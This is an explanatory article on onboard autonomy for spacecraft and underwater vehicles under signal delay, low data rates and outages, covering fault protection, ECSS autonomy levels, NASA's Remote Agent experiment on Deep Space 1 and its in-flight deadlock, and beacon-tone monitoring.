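# Onboard autonomy under communication delay in spacecraft and undersea vehicles

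## Why live control fails across space and under water

Onboard autonomy is an uncrewed vehicle's ability to keep working, and to survive failures, while nobody is steering it. *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), defines it as the capability to manage routine or contingency operations for a given period without intervention from the ground. Spacecraft far from Earth depend on it, as do autonomous underwater vehicles (AUVs), which are uncrewed submersibles that run without a control cable.

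The pilot of a small drone can see a tree through the camera and turn away in time. The controllers of a Mars rover or an AUV cannot steer around obstacles this way, for three reasons that people often confuse. The signal may take too long to arrive (delay), the link may carry too few bits per second (low data rate), or there may be no link at all (outage). Each problem needs a different remedy, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

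### Delay

One-way light time is the time a radio signal takes to travel between Earth and a spacecraft. Radio waves move at the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and Mars is on average about 225 million km away, so a signal takes about 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes, to cover that distance. If a Mars rover's wheel sticks, operators on Earth learn of it 12.5 minutes later, and even an instant reply takes another 12.5 minutes to arrive, so the rover receives no help until at least 25 minutes after the wheel sticks.

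The delay between Earth and Mars changes as the two planets move. NASA's *Space Communications* gives the distance to Mars as about 35 million miles (56 million km) at its closest and 250 million miles (402 million km) at its farthest, which means one-way delays of 3.1 and 22.4 minutes. The same page rounds these to 4 and 24 minutes, which is a little too high. NASA's *Speaking Percy's Language*, written by a Perseverance rover engineer, gives a more accurate range of 3 to 22 minutes. ESA's *Spacecraft event time vs. Earth receive time* gives the delay on the day the Curiosity rover landed as 13 minutes 48 seconds, the figure used by the operators of the Mars Express orbiter.

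Farther from Earth, a failure can do all its damage before anyone on the ground knows about it. In *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*, Morgan gives the example of Cassini, a Saturn orbiter run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), whose signals took well over an hour to reach Earth. If a valve failed to close after a routine pressure increase, the fuel tanks could reach a catastrophic pressure before the first abnormal reading arrived.

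Operators on Earth can control a vehicle despite the delay if it can stop and wait for instructions. A rover parked beside a rock loses only time while it waits. But a lander falling through an atmosphere cannot wait, and engineers call its descent a critical event, meaning a manoeuvre that must be completed on time and cannot safely be stopped.

### Low data rate

A link with a short delay can still carry very little data. Distance, antenna size and transmitter power all limit the rate, and a spacecraft has a small antenna and little power to spare.

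Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that in 1999 Deep Space 1, a NASA craft for testing new technology, had an uplink (data sent to the vehicle) of about 1 kilobit per second and a downlink (data sent back) of about 4 kilobits per second. They had to send up a software file that was 4.7 megabytes even after they had compressed it to a third of its original size. At 1 kilobit per second, that takes about ten and a half hours.

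Pictures come down slowly too. An uncompressed one-megapixel image with eight bits per pixel takes 33 minutes to send at 4 kilobits per second, plus the signal's travel time. Controllers therefore see only the readings and pictures that somebody chose beforehand to send down.

### Outage

Radio contact with Mars can fail completely during solar conjunction, when Mars passes behind the Sun as seen from Earth. This happens about every 26 months. The Sun's charged particles garble a radio signal well before the solar disk blocks it. McBrayer, Chai and Judd, in *Communication Delays, Disruptions, and Blackouts for Crewed Mars Missions*, calculated the length of the disruption for conjunctions between 2034 and 2049. If the link fails whenever Mars appears within 2 degrees of the Sun, the average outage is about 12 days. At 3 degrees, it is almost 20. Controllers of robotic missions plan for these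 outages and pause their vehicles' normal operations.

The same study shows why it helps to distinguish delay from outage. Engineers could place a relay spacecraft at a stable point on Earth's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of or behind the planet, and send signals around the Sun. That would remove the outage, but the longer path would add about five minutes to the one-way delay. Lasers promise much higher data rates than radio, but McBrayer and colleagues rate them less dependable near conjunction than Ka-band, the highest-frequency radio band they compare.

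Other outages come without warning. Morgan lists failed ground antennas, interference, broken hardware, a spacecraft pointing the wrong way, and a command that switches off the radio by mistake. Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which starts recovery actions if no command arrives within a set time.

### Radio and sound in seawater

Under water the distances are tiny by comparison, and the trouble is the water itself. Seawater conducts electricity, and a conductor absorbs radio waves. The skin depth δ is the distance over which the amplitude of the wave falls to about 37 percent (1/e) of its starting value:

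δ = 1 / √(π f μ σ)

Here f is the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of the water (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre, practically the same as in a vacuum), and σ is its conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre for seawater. At 10 kHz the product under the root is about 0.158 and its square root is about 0.40, so the skin depth is about 2.5 metres. At a depth of ten metres, only 2 percent of the amplitude is left.

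Lower radio frequencies reach deeper under water, but doubling the depth means dividing the frequency by four, which leaves a narrower channel for data and requires a larger antenna. Satellite links use frequencies above a billion hertz, where this relationship is only approximate and a radio wave fades within about a centimetre of seawater. An AUV must therefore surface and hold its antenna in the air to use a satellite. GPS uses similar frequencies, so a vehicle also loses its fix when it dives.

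Sound travels through seawater much better than radio does, but at only about 1,500 metres per second. A message to a vehicle 10 km away takes 6.7 seconds to arrive, and the reply comes back 13.3 seconds after the message was sent. In 6.7 seconds, a radio signal in space covers two million km, about five times the distance to the Moon.

Acoustic modems also have low data rates. Over several kilometres they typically carry from tens of bits to a few thousand bits per second, and they reach tens of kilobits per second only at short range. Water absorbs high-frequency sound quickly, so only low frequencies travel far, and echoes from the surface and the seabed distort the signal. The one-megapixel image would take more than two hours to send at 1 kilobit per second.

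An AUV near its support ship can exchange short status messages and simple orders, but it cannot send live video. Once it leaves acoustic range, it has no link until it surfaces, and under sea ice it may be unable to surface. Long outages are occasional and predictable for a Mars orbiter but routine for many AUVs.

### Command sequences and flight rules

Operators usually work around these limits by planning ahead. They write and check a command sequence, which is a list of timed commands. The vehicle carries it out, and the operators read the results and write the next one. Nayak and colleagues describe this as the standard practice of the 1990s, when a large, highly skilled team built each sequence so that it met every known operating constraint.

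Some of those constraints are flight rules, written operating limits that no command may break. A rule might cap the number of devices that draw power at once. Morgan describes mistakes that show why these rules are needed, such as a sequence that turns on so many components together that the voltage drops across the whole spacecraft and the computers lose their memory. ECSS also requires that the spacecraft be designed so that no single command carried out at the wrong time can lead to the loss of the mission. For a dangerous function, designers can require two separate commands, one to arm and one to fire.

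*Activity Planning for the Mars Exploration Rovers* describes how the team planned activities for Spirit and Opportunity, the twin rovers that landed in 2004. Each day the team worked under time pressure to produce a plan for the next day that met limits on resources, safety and timing, while scientists asked for more observations than a rover could fit in. Planning software on Earth helped the staff with scheduling.

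Perseverance's engineers must also schedule when to send the plan. They end each shift by reviewing a sheet that gives the exact time to transmit each set of commands. They need a reserved slot on NASA's Deep Space Network of large antennas, and the antenna must point at Mars at the right time for the commands to reach the rover, which wakes up and turns its own antenna towards Earth to receive them.

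Mars operations move much more slowly than light time suggests. NASA compares Perseverance to a driver in a desert who gets no more than one phone call a day. Until early 2026, the rover relied on people to work out its exact position after a drive, and that exchange could take a day or more. At Mars's average distance, a signal takes 25 minutes to travel there and back, but with one contact a day, the interval between exchanges is more than fifty times as long.

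Better planning tools do not by themselves change this routine. The trade publication R&D World reports that a Claude model from the AI company Anthropic used orbital images to choose the route for a Perseverance drive. Engineers still ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 telemetry variables, before they sent anything to Mars.

### Fault protection and safe mode

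No sequence covers everything that can go wrong, so spacecraft also carry fault protection, which is onboard software that detects failures and responds to them without waiting for Earth. In the JPL designs that Morgan describes, a monitor compares a measurement with a preset threshold. It may also count consecutive readings that cross the threshold, so that one stray value does not trigger a response. If the fault persists, the monitor triggers a response that engineers wrote before launch.

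Under Morgan's rule, engineers should put a response on board only where the ground cannot practically react, or cannot react in time. People still handle the diagnosis and the return to normal operations. ECSS requirements divide the work in much the same way. A failure that one layer of software cannot handle goes to the layer above, with the ground at the top, and no mission design may depend on the ground reacting in less than a set number of hours.

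Fault protection also rests on simplifying assumptions. Morgan writes that designers assume one fault at a time and treat further alarms during a response as symptoms of the first. They usually do not have to guard against their own design errors or operators' mistakes. These assumptions keep the software's behaviour predictable, which matters when nobody can step in, but they leave gaps in protection.

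The most general response is safe mode, in which a spacecraft stops its activities, keeps its power and temperature stable, and waits for instructions. On a typical JPL craft, the software switches off everything nonessential, turns the craft to an attitude that keeps its temperature safe, changes to an antenna that needs less exact pointing, and ends the running sequence.

A JPL rule, reproduced in NASA's design principles for flight software, bases the time a spacecraft must be able to wait like this on the interval between planned contacts, and gives 14 days as typical. For deep-space missions, ECSS recommends at least the longest solar conjunction plus ten days, so a Mars craft facing a 20-day conjunction would have to last at least 30 days.

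Safe mode protects a spacecraft only if it is well designed. The same NASA page cites the Lewis satellite, whose loss investigators traced directly to a technically flawed safe mode. The operations team had relied on that unproven mode and had not monitored the spacecraft adequately in its first days.

Stopping can also be the wrong response. Morgan writes that during a critical event, fault protection must put finishing the event on time ahead of the spacecraft's safety. Most underwater vehicles have a fallback that spacecraft lack, which is to abort the mission and rise to the surface, releasing a drop weight if necessary.

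### The ECSS levels of autonomy

Vehicles differ in how much they do alone when nothing has gone wrong. The ECSS standard sorts this routine work into four levels. It gives no example missions, so the level assigned to each example here is a matter of judgement.

| Level | Who determines the actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Controllers on the ground, in real time; the craft stores a few commands for safety | A controller switches on an instrument while the satellite passes overhead and watches the result |
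| E2 | People on the ground, in advance; the craft runs their stored schedule | An orbiter takes a picture at a time that its team loaded the day before |
| E3 | The craft adapts to events, within procedures that people wrote | Perseverance steers around a rock on the way to a destination its team chose |
| E4 | The craft replans its own activities to reach goals that people set | Deep Space 1 receives goals for a period, and its onboard planner works out the schedule (goal-based commanding) |

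Live control falls under E1, and delay, low data rate and outage make a mission more likely to need the levels in the lower rows of the table. One vehicle can work at several levels at once. Perseverance, for example, runs a stored plan (E2) that contains a self-steered drive (E3). ECSS treats fault protection separately from these levels, so an E2 spacecraft may still have elaborate emergency responses. The levels also do not measure danger, since a stored E2 sequence can contain a fatal command and an E4 planner might control only a camera.

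Other clauses of the ECSS standard matter more than the autonomy level in limiting a vehicle's authority. The ground must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off individually. In normal modes, a function that the ground has disabled must stay disabled until the ground enables it again. The craft must report every autonomous action that changes its configuration or requires a response from Earth. It must also block any mode change that its designers did not prepare it for. Controllers can force such a change, for instance to shut a spacecraft down permanently, but the standard's safety requirements then no longer apply.

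## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

Remote Agent was a set of onboard artificial intelligence programs that planned a spacecraft's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults. NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL built it, and in May 1999 it commanded several systems of Deep Space 1 for about 35 hours, becoming the first AI software to control a working spacecraft. Rayman, Varghese and colleagues (1999), in *Results from the Deep Space 1 Technology Validation Mission*, explain that NASA expected the mission to be risky. The agency launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to test twelve new technologies, including an ion engine and a system of beacon tones, so that later science missions would not be the first to use them.

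Operators normally send a spacecraft a sequence of commands. With Remote Agent, they could instead send goals and let the onboard software choose the commands, an approach called goal-based commanding. A goal might be to photograph certain asteroids over the next week while thrusting 90 percent of the time. For the flight test, the operators set only two goals, which were to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's position and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Nayak and colleagues justify the approach by noting that operators do not know the exact conditions on the spacecraft at each moment. Onboard software can read the sensors and choose the steps accordingly.

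Operators could hand control to Remote Agent gradually. They could still send single commands, have it run an ordinary sequence, or send a finished plan for it to carry out.

### From a goal to a camera command

Deep Space 1 photographed asteroids against the background stars, and its navigation software, AutoNav, could calculate the spacecraft's position from the apparent positions of several asteroids. The goal of spending an hour finding the spacecraft's position passed through three parts of Remote Agent before the camera took a picture. A fourth part checked the results.

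The mission manager stored the goals for the whole test. It picked out those for the coming period and gave them to the planner/scheduler.

The planner began with an incomplete plan and added tasks until the plan satisfied every constraint in its model of the spacecraft. The model required pictures of asteroids for position-finding, so the planner requested a list of targets from AutoNav. Each picture required the camera to be on and pointing at the asteroid. If the spacecraft was pointing elsewhere, the planner added a turn and obtained its duration from the attitude-control software. It also added up the power each activity would draw. The ion engine had to be in standby immediately before and after thrusting, and the spacecraft had to hold one direction while it thrust. The model set aside 2,416 watts for the engine.

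When two requirements conflicted, the planner undid its latest choice and tried another, a method called backtracking. If there was no time to photograph every asteroid, it dropped the low-priority ones.

Remote Agent's planner used flight rules to build its plans, whereas in ordinary operations people write a sequence and then check it against the rules. A missing or mistaken rule in the planner's model could therefore produce a bad plan that the planner could not detect.

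The executive broke each task in the finished plan into commands, sent them one at a time, and checked their effects. While the camera was taking pictures, the executive also had to keep it switched on and try to restore power if it went off. The plan gave ranges of times for many tasks, so a short delay did not necessarily make the plan unusable.

Livingstone, the diagnosis module, tracked the executive's commands and compared them with sensor readings. It worked with broad categories, such as "current is zero" or "current is not zero", and gave each component a short list of possible modes. A switch's modes, for example, included on, off, stuck on and stuck off. Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of modes consistent with all the commands and readings.

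Suppose the executive commands a switch off and the position sensor still reads "on". If current is still flowing, a stuck switch explains both readings with a single fault. If the current has stopped, a faulty position sensor is more likely. Every component in the model had an "unknown" mode, so Livingstone could report failures that engineers had not foreseen.

A plan for the flight contained 15 to 25 activities and took the planner between 50 and 90 minutes to produce, using about a quarter of a slow processor's time. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999) gives the round-trip light time that week as 14 minutes, so a team on Earth with a plan ready could have sent it before the onboard planner finished making one. The planner saved time by replacing human work, which took days for a new plan according to Pandu Nayak, one of the project's managers.

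### The stuck camera switch

The operators simulated a fault to test replanning. The plan called for switching the camera off after it took the asteroid pictures, but the flight software fed Remote Agent false readings showing that the camera was still on.

Livingstone inferred a fault in the switch and proposed a recovery, such as sending the command again. The executive tried it, but the readings did not change. After repeated failures, Livingstone classed the switch as permanently stuck. The executive could no longer complete the task, and later tasks might have depended on the camera being off. It therefore discarded the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into a standby state and requested a new plan, giving the planner the spacecraft's current state, including the stuck switch. The new plan left the camera on and allowed for the power it would use.

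In March 1999 the Deep Space 1 project decided that Remote Agent must not switch the camera off, because of concerns about temperature. The team therefore kept the simulated fault active for the whole scenario and made sure the software never issued the switch commands. The planner did replan in response to the fault, which also enforced the project's restriction, but the scenario did not test the hardware.

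### From main control software to experiment

Remote Agent began as part of the spacecraft's main flight software. After a six-month prototype in 1995, its developers joined the flight software team and worked there until early 1997. In March 1997 the project overhauled the software, basing it on code from Mars Pathfinder, an earlier mission. Remote Agent became an experiment that would run for at most six days during a quiet part of the flight.

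The schedule largely explains the change. Rayman and colleagues write that the project started its first study only 39 months before launch, very little time for a deep-space mission, and still had to postpone the launch from July to October 1998. The spacecraft's main computer had no backup. Conventional software could fly the mission without Remote Agent, and the success criteria allowed for its failure because they required results from any three of a group of six technologies that included it.

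Deep Space 1 launched without Remote Agent in its software. The team uploaded it in May 1999, using compression to cut the upload time from more than 31 hours to about ten and a half.

Remote Agent cost $8 million to develop: $0.5 million for the prototype, $4.5 million for work on it as the main flight software, and $3 million for the experiment.

### Limits on Remote Agent's authority

All messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft passed through an experiment manager, a small program in the conventional flight software. The manager started Remote Agent and could stop it normally or kill it. When Remote Agent was not running, the manager discarded any messages meant for it, so the other programs did not need to track whether it was on.

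Either the ground or the onboard fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command. Fault protection stayed active during the experiment so that the spacecraft's safety would not depend on the new software. Engineers set Remote Agent's thresholds slightly lower than fault protection's, so that Remote Agent would react to a fault first. If it failed to fix the problem quickly enough, fault protection would shut it down and deal with the fault itself.

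The project also limited Remote Agent to 32 of the computer's 128 megabytes of memory and 45 percent of processor time, and gave it lower priority than the program that ran ordinary sequences. Engineers tested these limits on the ground with a script written to exceed them.

Remote Agent could command equipment such as the ion engine and the camera, but it did not run the whole spacecraft. Its model allowed only turns that kept the solar panels facing the Sun. Livingstone also monitored some equipment that Remote Agent could not command, and could request an end to the experiment if that equipment entered a state outside the test's scope.

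To guard against improper commands, specialists in each subsystem reviewed command records from ground runs, and software checked the commands against the flight rules. These preflight checks covered the expected course of the scenarios, but not every plan that Remote Agent might make in response to a fault. For plans the checks did not cover, the project relied on the planner's own model and on the ability to shut down the whole experiment.

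The operators fixed the scenarios in advance and held two rehearsals, one covering the first hours of a 12-hour scenario and the other a complete two-day scenario. They also ran an identical planner on Earth, partly to reassure the spacecraft team, who were less comfortable with the planner than with the other modules.

| Scenario | Main contents | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Plan made on the ground, asteroid pictures, a simulated sensor fault, no ion thrust | Cancelled for lack of time |
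| 6 days | Onboard planning, about four days of thrust, several simulated faults | Replaced in March 1999 |
| 2 days | Shorter version with about 12 hours of thrust and the camera always on | Started on 17 May and stopped after 29 hours |
| 6 hours | Three simulated faults, ion thrust and two plans in succession | Ran on 21 May, but without the thrust |

### Testing before flight

Software that writes its own plans can behave in far more ways than anyone can test. The most realistic testbeds, which used spare flight hardware, ran only in real time, and the rest of the project needed them too. The team managed 10 runs in four weeks on one of them. The team therefore ran hundreds of test variations on cheaper simulators that could skip idle periods, and kept the realistic testbeds for the expected scenarios and a few safety requirements.

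Nayak and colleagues report that the team found and fixed over 800 bugs on the cheaper machines in six months. The formal tracking system lists only 580 problem reports over two years, probably because developers fixed many bugs without filing a report.

From January 1999, a board of senior team members examined each proposed code change line by line. It received 66 requests and rejected 18, including six of the last ten. Every fix altered code that had already passed several rounds of tests, and there was less time to repeat those tests as the flight approached. The board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and choose a scenario that would avoid it.

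The planner caused the most trouble in these last months. Usually it was working correctly but backtracked so much that it could not find a plan in the time allowed. Its testers had assumed that turns took at most 20 minutes, but some took more than an hour. The shorter two-day scenario also removed the slack between activities that had made planning easy.

The method for choosing tests also had a gap. It covered every pair of values for the planner's settings but could miss failures that depended on three quantities together. One failure depended on the combination of the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next set of pictures, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid.

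For the two-day scenario, the team focused on when a fault might force a new plan. Two days contain 172,800 seconds, too many start times to test individually. The team used the planner's model to identify 25 times at which the plan's structure would change, and ran 88 tests at or around them. The tests exposed two more bugs. The team calculated that the planner would still fail at about 0.5 percent of start times, or roughly 14 minutes in total across the two days, and wrote procedures for continuing the experiment if that happened.

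### The flight of 17 to 21 May 1999

The project had reserved three weeks for the experiment, starting on 10 May. On 6 May an unrelated fault put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project also took back the third week to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. With one week left, the team skipped the 12-hour scenario, which was meant to build confidence, and went straight to the two-day one. Nayak and colleagues interpret the project's agreement to this as a sign of confidence.

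At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 May, a message from the spacecraft confirmed the start. Almost at once, the team was surprised to see the planner backtracking much more than it had on the ground the day before. The file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the one on the testbed, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem. It still produced a correct plan. The team took this as evidence of robustness, and the plan supports that view, but the team had also rehearsed with the wrong input despite its care.

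The staged camera fault came next, and Remote Agent replanned as intended. It turned the spacecraft towards the asteroids, took the pictures while out of contact with Earth, and started the ion engine.

At around 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the team realised that the engine had not stopped when it should have. Telemetry showed that Remote Agent was still running but no longer carrying out its plan. The spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. Operators sent low-level commands through the executive to gather more information, then ended the run that afternoon. The team estimated that the run had met 70 percent of its objectives.

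### How the executive deadlocked

By late afternoon the team had found the cause, a race condition in the executive. The executive ran several threads, which are streams of instructions that take turns on a shared processor. Two threads had to exchange signals, but the code for this lacked a critical section, a stretch of code protected from interruption. The result could therefore depend on which thread ran first.

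A missing critical section can stop a program like this:

1. Thread A checks whether thread B has sent a signal. It has not, so A prepares to wait for one.
2. Before A starts waiting, the processor switches to B.
3. B sends its signal. Nothing is waiting for it yet, so the signal has no effect.
4. B then waits for a signal from A.
5. A resumes and starts waiting for the signal it has already missed.

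Neither thread can now continue, which is called deadlock. Running steps 1 and 5 as one uninterrupted operation would prevent it. On Deep Space 1, two threads of the executive each waited for an event from the other, so the executive never sent the command to stop the engine.

The bug had never appeared in such a race on the ground. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes Nicola Muscettola, a computer scientist on the team, as saying that they had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth. If the odds were the same in flight, 3,000 runs without a failure would put the failure rate there below about one in 1,000 per run, with 95 percent confidence. The bug appeared on the first run in space. Either the team was very unlucky or the timing on the spacecraft differed from that on the testbeds, in which case the ground runs gave little protection.

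### A new scenario without the patch

The team quickly wrote a patch for the bug and spent about 10 hours overnight designing and testing a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30 percent of its objectives. On Wednesday the project accepted the scenario but rejected the patch.

The project agreed to run software with a known fault because a patch would have changed the code, and the team could not show in one night of testing that the change was harmless. The scenario changed only the goals and simulated faults given to code that the team had tested for months. The board had left bugs unfixed before the flight for the same reason.

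The project also argued from experience on the ground that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. This argument was weaker because the same experience had not led the project to expect Tuesday's deadlock. The better reasons for going ahead were that the first deadlock had done no damage, the operators could end the experiment with one command, and the team had prepared a procedure for meeting most of the objectives even if the executive deadlocked again.

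The second run began on Friday morning, 21 May. Remote Agent handled the three simulated faults correctly. It reset an electronics unit that had stopped communicating, identified a sensor, rather than the device it measured, as faulty, and switched to a control mode that did not need the thruster whose valve was stuck.

Remote Agent did not start the ion engine. A reading that should have confirmed one of the steps before ignition was lost somewhere between the flight software and the experiment manager, so Remote Agent's estimate of the engine's state was no longer correct. Without confirmation, it stopped the start-up, which was the right response to the information it had, and continued with the rest of the plan.

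The team had known that a lost message could cause this. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have corrected the estimate, but the developers had considered that beyond the scope of the experiment. The mismatch was harmless. It could have been worse if Remote Agent had wrongly inferred that a step was complete, because every later command would have been based on that error.

### What SPIN found before the flight

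Testing runs a program many times and catches a timing bug only if the dangerous timing happens to come up. A model checker explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of the program. The number of orders grows fast. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways.

Early in Remote Agent's development, a group at Ames used the SPIN model checker on part of the executive. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that it exposed five concurrency errors, which are errors in how simultaneous processes interact. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. The method was laborious because people had to simplify the Lisp code and translate it by hand into a form SPIN could read.

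The deadlock in space occurred in a neighbouring part of the executive that this first analysis had not covered. A second analysis after the flight quickly found the error, which had the same structure as one of the five the group had found before. Searching the rest of the executive for that pattern might have prevented the failure.

Remote Agent's developers had focused their tests on the models of the spacecraft and expected to test the underlying programs along the way. After the flight they recommended formally verifying those programs first. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues argue in their validation report, *Remote Agent Experiment*, that several missions can share the cost of this verification, because a new mission needs new models but can reuse the planner, executive and diagnosis module.

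### How its supporters and project managers judged it

The team reported that the two runs had met 100 percent of its objectives, and NASA made Remote Agent joint winner of its Software of the Year award for 1999. The figure is accurate, but the objectives were a list of abilities to demonstrate, such as making a plan on board or replanning after a fault, and each needed only one success. The missed engine start on Friday did not lower the total because Remote Agent had started the engine on Monday's run. The runs' reliability was much less impressive, with two unplanned failures in 35 hours.

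People found the bug that caused the deadlock, with help from Remote Agent's telemetry and its responses to low-level commands. Livingstone could not have found it, because its models described the spacecraft's hardware and not the executive's threads. JPL gave the software too much credit when it presented the deadlock as a success on the grounds that Remote Agent had supplied all the clues needed to diagnose it.

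Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, said the bug was easy to correct and its discovery was a good illustration of why new technology needs testing in space. He and his colleagues later described the experiment as a restricted case in preparation for more ambitious ones. They viewed it favourably but did not go as far as saying that Remote Agent was ready to run a mission.

In August 1997, David Lehman, the project manager, wrote that persuading someone in his position would require explaining how the software would make a manager's life easier and how anyone could test it, when ordinary flight software was already hard to test. After the flight, the team answered that Remote Agent could reduce the need for ground staff and antenna time, and that engineers could test its layers separately. The team also conceded that possible interactions between subsystems made it hard to guarantee correct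 behaviour in all circumstances.

Its list of lessons included further obstacles for a manager. Only one or two people on the team knew how to write goals in a form the planner could use. Late changes to the models required so much retesting that the team sometimes imposed an operating restriction instead. No method yet existed for describing how Remote Agent would behave in a new situation. This made it difficult to state the limits within which it would act correctly, and a project manager has to approve those limits before delegating authority to software.

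### Later uses

No later mission adopted all of Remote Agent as its control software. Its developers rewrote the planner and Livingstone in C++ and planned to fly Livingstone on two experimental space planes, the X-34 and X-37. NASA cancelled the X-34 in 2001 before its first powered flight. A newer version of Livingstone flew on the Earth Observing-1 satellite in 2004.

The planner had more influence. Its successor, EUROPA, became part of the software that helped people on Earth schedule the daily activities of the Spirit and Opportunity rovers. Staff could change or reject its proposals before anything went to the rover. EUROPA later became part of T-REX, a planning system for AUVs.

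## Beacon tones and summarized telemetry

Deep Space 1 also carried an experiment in sending less data to Earth. Operators of deep-space craft traditionally download engineering readings, or telemetry, daily or several times a week, and most of the readings show nothing wrong. In beacon monitoring, software on the spacecraft checks the readings and transmits a beacon tone, a simple radio signal that indicates only how urgently the craft needs attention. If the tone indicates that contact is needed, the operators book a large antenna and download a summary of events since the last contact. DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, in *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, trace the idea to the need to fit a mission to Pluto into a tight NASA budget.

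### Four tones and silence

| Tone | Subcarrier | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 20 kHz | Everything works as expected, and nobody needs to download telemetry | An ordinary day of cruising |
| Interesting | 25 kHz | Something harmless has happened, so make contact when convenient | A device reset itself after a radiation hit |
| Important | 30 kHz | Make contact within a certain time, or the craft's condition may worsen or data may be lost | The memory is nearly full |
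| Urgent | 35 kHz | The craft cannot recover without help and needs it immediately | A power unit has failed |

Each mission can set its own deadlines. JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations* gives the example of one tone that means contact is needed within a month and another that means it is needed within a week.

A beacon may be silent because it is switched off, because the antenna is pointing away from Earth, or because a fault has stopped the transmission. In *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues add that a healthy spacecraft may be busy with something more important. Operators therefore have to consider how long the silence has lasted and which tones came before it.

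The planners of SIRTF, an infrared space telescope, considered a cheaper scheme with a single tone for "help". Listening for it every two hours would have let them learn of a problem sooner than their regular contacts, which were 12 hours apart. But a healthy telescope would have been silent, just like one too badly damaged to transmit. A regular "nominal" tone avoids this problem because its absence serves as a warning.

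### How a receiver finds a tone

To send a tone, the transmitter modulates its radio carrier with a lower-frequency square wave called the subcarrier. This suppresses the carrier and moves its power to frequencies on either side. The nominal tone produces peaks 20 kHz above and below the carrier frequency, with weaker pairs farther out. The receiver searches for two peaks 40 kHz apart, or 50, 60 or 70 kHz apart for the other tones. The spacing identifies the message, so the receiver can tolerate some error in the predicted carrier frequency.

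The detection software divides the recording into short stretches and computes the spectrum of each. It shifts the spectra to cancel any drift in frequency, then adds them together so that the random noise averages out and the peaks are easier to detect. It then compares the strongest of the four candidate tones with a threshold and reports "no signal" if that tone falls below it.

The goal was to detect a tone reliably at 0 dB-Hz using 1,000 seconds of signal, or about 17 minutes. At 0 dB-Hz, the received signal power P equals the noise power in one hertz of bandwidth, N₀:

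P / N₀ = 10^(0/10) = 1 Hz

Ordinary telemetry needs far more power. Even with perfect error correction, a link carrying R bits per second requires

P / N₀ ≥ R ln 2

Telemetry at Deep Space 1's rate of 4 kilobits per second requires about 2,800 times the signal power set as the goal for detecting a beacon tone. A smaller antenna can therefore pick up the tone.

A beacon tone conveys very little information. A choice among four tones carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and counting silence as a fifth outcome raises this to 2.3 bits. Both figures assume that all outcomes are equally likely. If a daily tone is nominal 97 percent of the time and each of the other three has a 1 percent chance, it carries about a quarter of a bit on average. By comparison, the telemetry link could deliver four million bits in 1,000 seconds.

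### How the summarizer works

When a tone calls for contact, operators need to know what happened, but the spacecraft cannot store every reading or send them all in one session. A program called the summarizer selects what to keep:

1. It reads the sensors as often as once a second and calculates minimums, maximums, averages and rates of change.
2. It identifies the current activity, such as cruising, thrusting with the ion engine or manoeuvring. Only one activity can apply at a time.
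3. It applies the limits for that activity. It can ignore the ion engine's sensors while the engine is off, for example, or allow faster rotation during a manoeuvre.
4. If a value crosses a limit, it opens an "episode" and saves data from that sensor and related ones. With a five-minute setting, the record runs from five minutes before the episode to five minutes after it, with the earlier part in one-minute summaries.
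5. At the next download, it sends a list of events first, then the episodes, then periodic snapshots of all the sensor channels, and finally any extra data that engineers requested.

The snapshots are taken about every 15 minutes, whether or not a limit has been crossed. They are too far apart to show a brief fault in detail, but they cover the time between episodes.

### Limits learned from normal data

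Engineers usually set an alarm limit wide enough for the worst conditions they expect, which can hide a fault that occurs in milder conditions. The beacon team also tried limits that change with conditions. On the ground, they trained a neural network on readings from normal operation to calculate a sensor's high and low limits from the behaviour of other sensors. They then sent the resulting functions to the spacecraft.

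In a test on 81 days of recorded data, the learned limits followed the slow drift of the solar panels' temperatures much more closely than the fixed limits did. In another ground test, the learned limits revealed that a heater had switched on unexpectedly when the panels turned away from the Sun during a manoeuvre, although nobody had described that event to the network in advance. Training on normal data carries a risk, because a network will learn to accept any fault already present in the data.

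In flight, a shortage of memory restricted the learned limits to ten temperature sensors. Readings crossed these limits three times during the main mission. Two of the crossings were false alarms that occurred because the spacecraft had turned to photograph asteroids for navigation. The team had not explained the third when it wrote its report.

Fault protection continued to use only fixed limits, probably because a false alarm there could halt the command sequence and shut down the ion engine, while one in the summarizer produces some unnecessary data. Engineers can also inspect a fixed threshold and test both sides of it before launch, which is harder when the limit depends on other readings.

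### What happened in flight

The team held 12 tone test sessions between January and April 1999. In the first, the receiver found all four tones in about five minutes. In three of the April tests, the onboard software supplied the tone and the engineer at the detector did not know which to expect. The detector found the 25 kHz tone each time. It found the weakest tone in the test log in 15 seconds. That was a good result, but the tone measured 4.2 dB-Hz, 2.6 times the power of the 0 dB-Hz goal, which the flight tests never reached.

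Detection also needed more human help than the team intended. The received frequency often differed from the prediction by 4 kHz or more, and engineers corrected for the difference by hand. In two tests, they had to look at the ordinary carrier first to find the right correction.

Taking navigation pictures made the tone even harder to detect, because it changed the temperature of the oscillator that set the tone's frequency. The frequency could then drift by more than 6 Hz per second, too fast for the detector to follow a weak signal. The team recommended waiting four hours after imaging for the temperature to settle. That is easy for a scheduled tone, but a fault that heats or cools the oscillator could cause the same drift just when operators most need to detect the tone.

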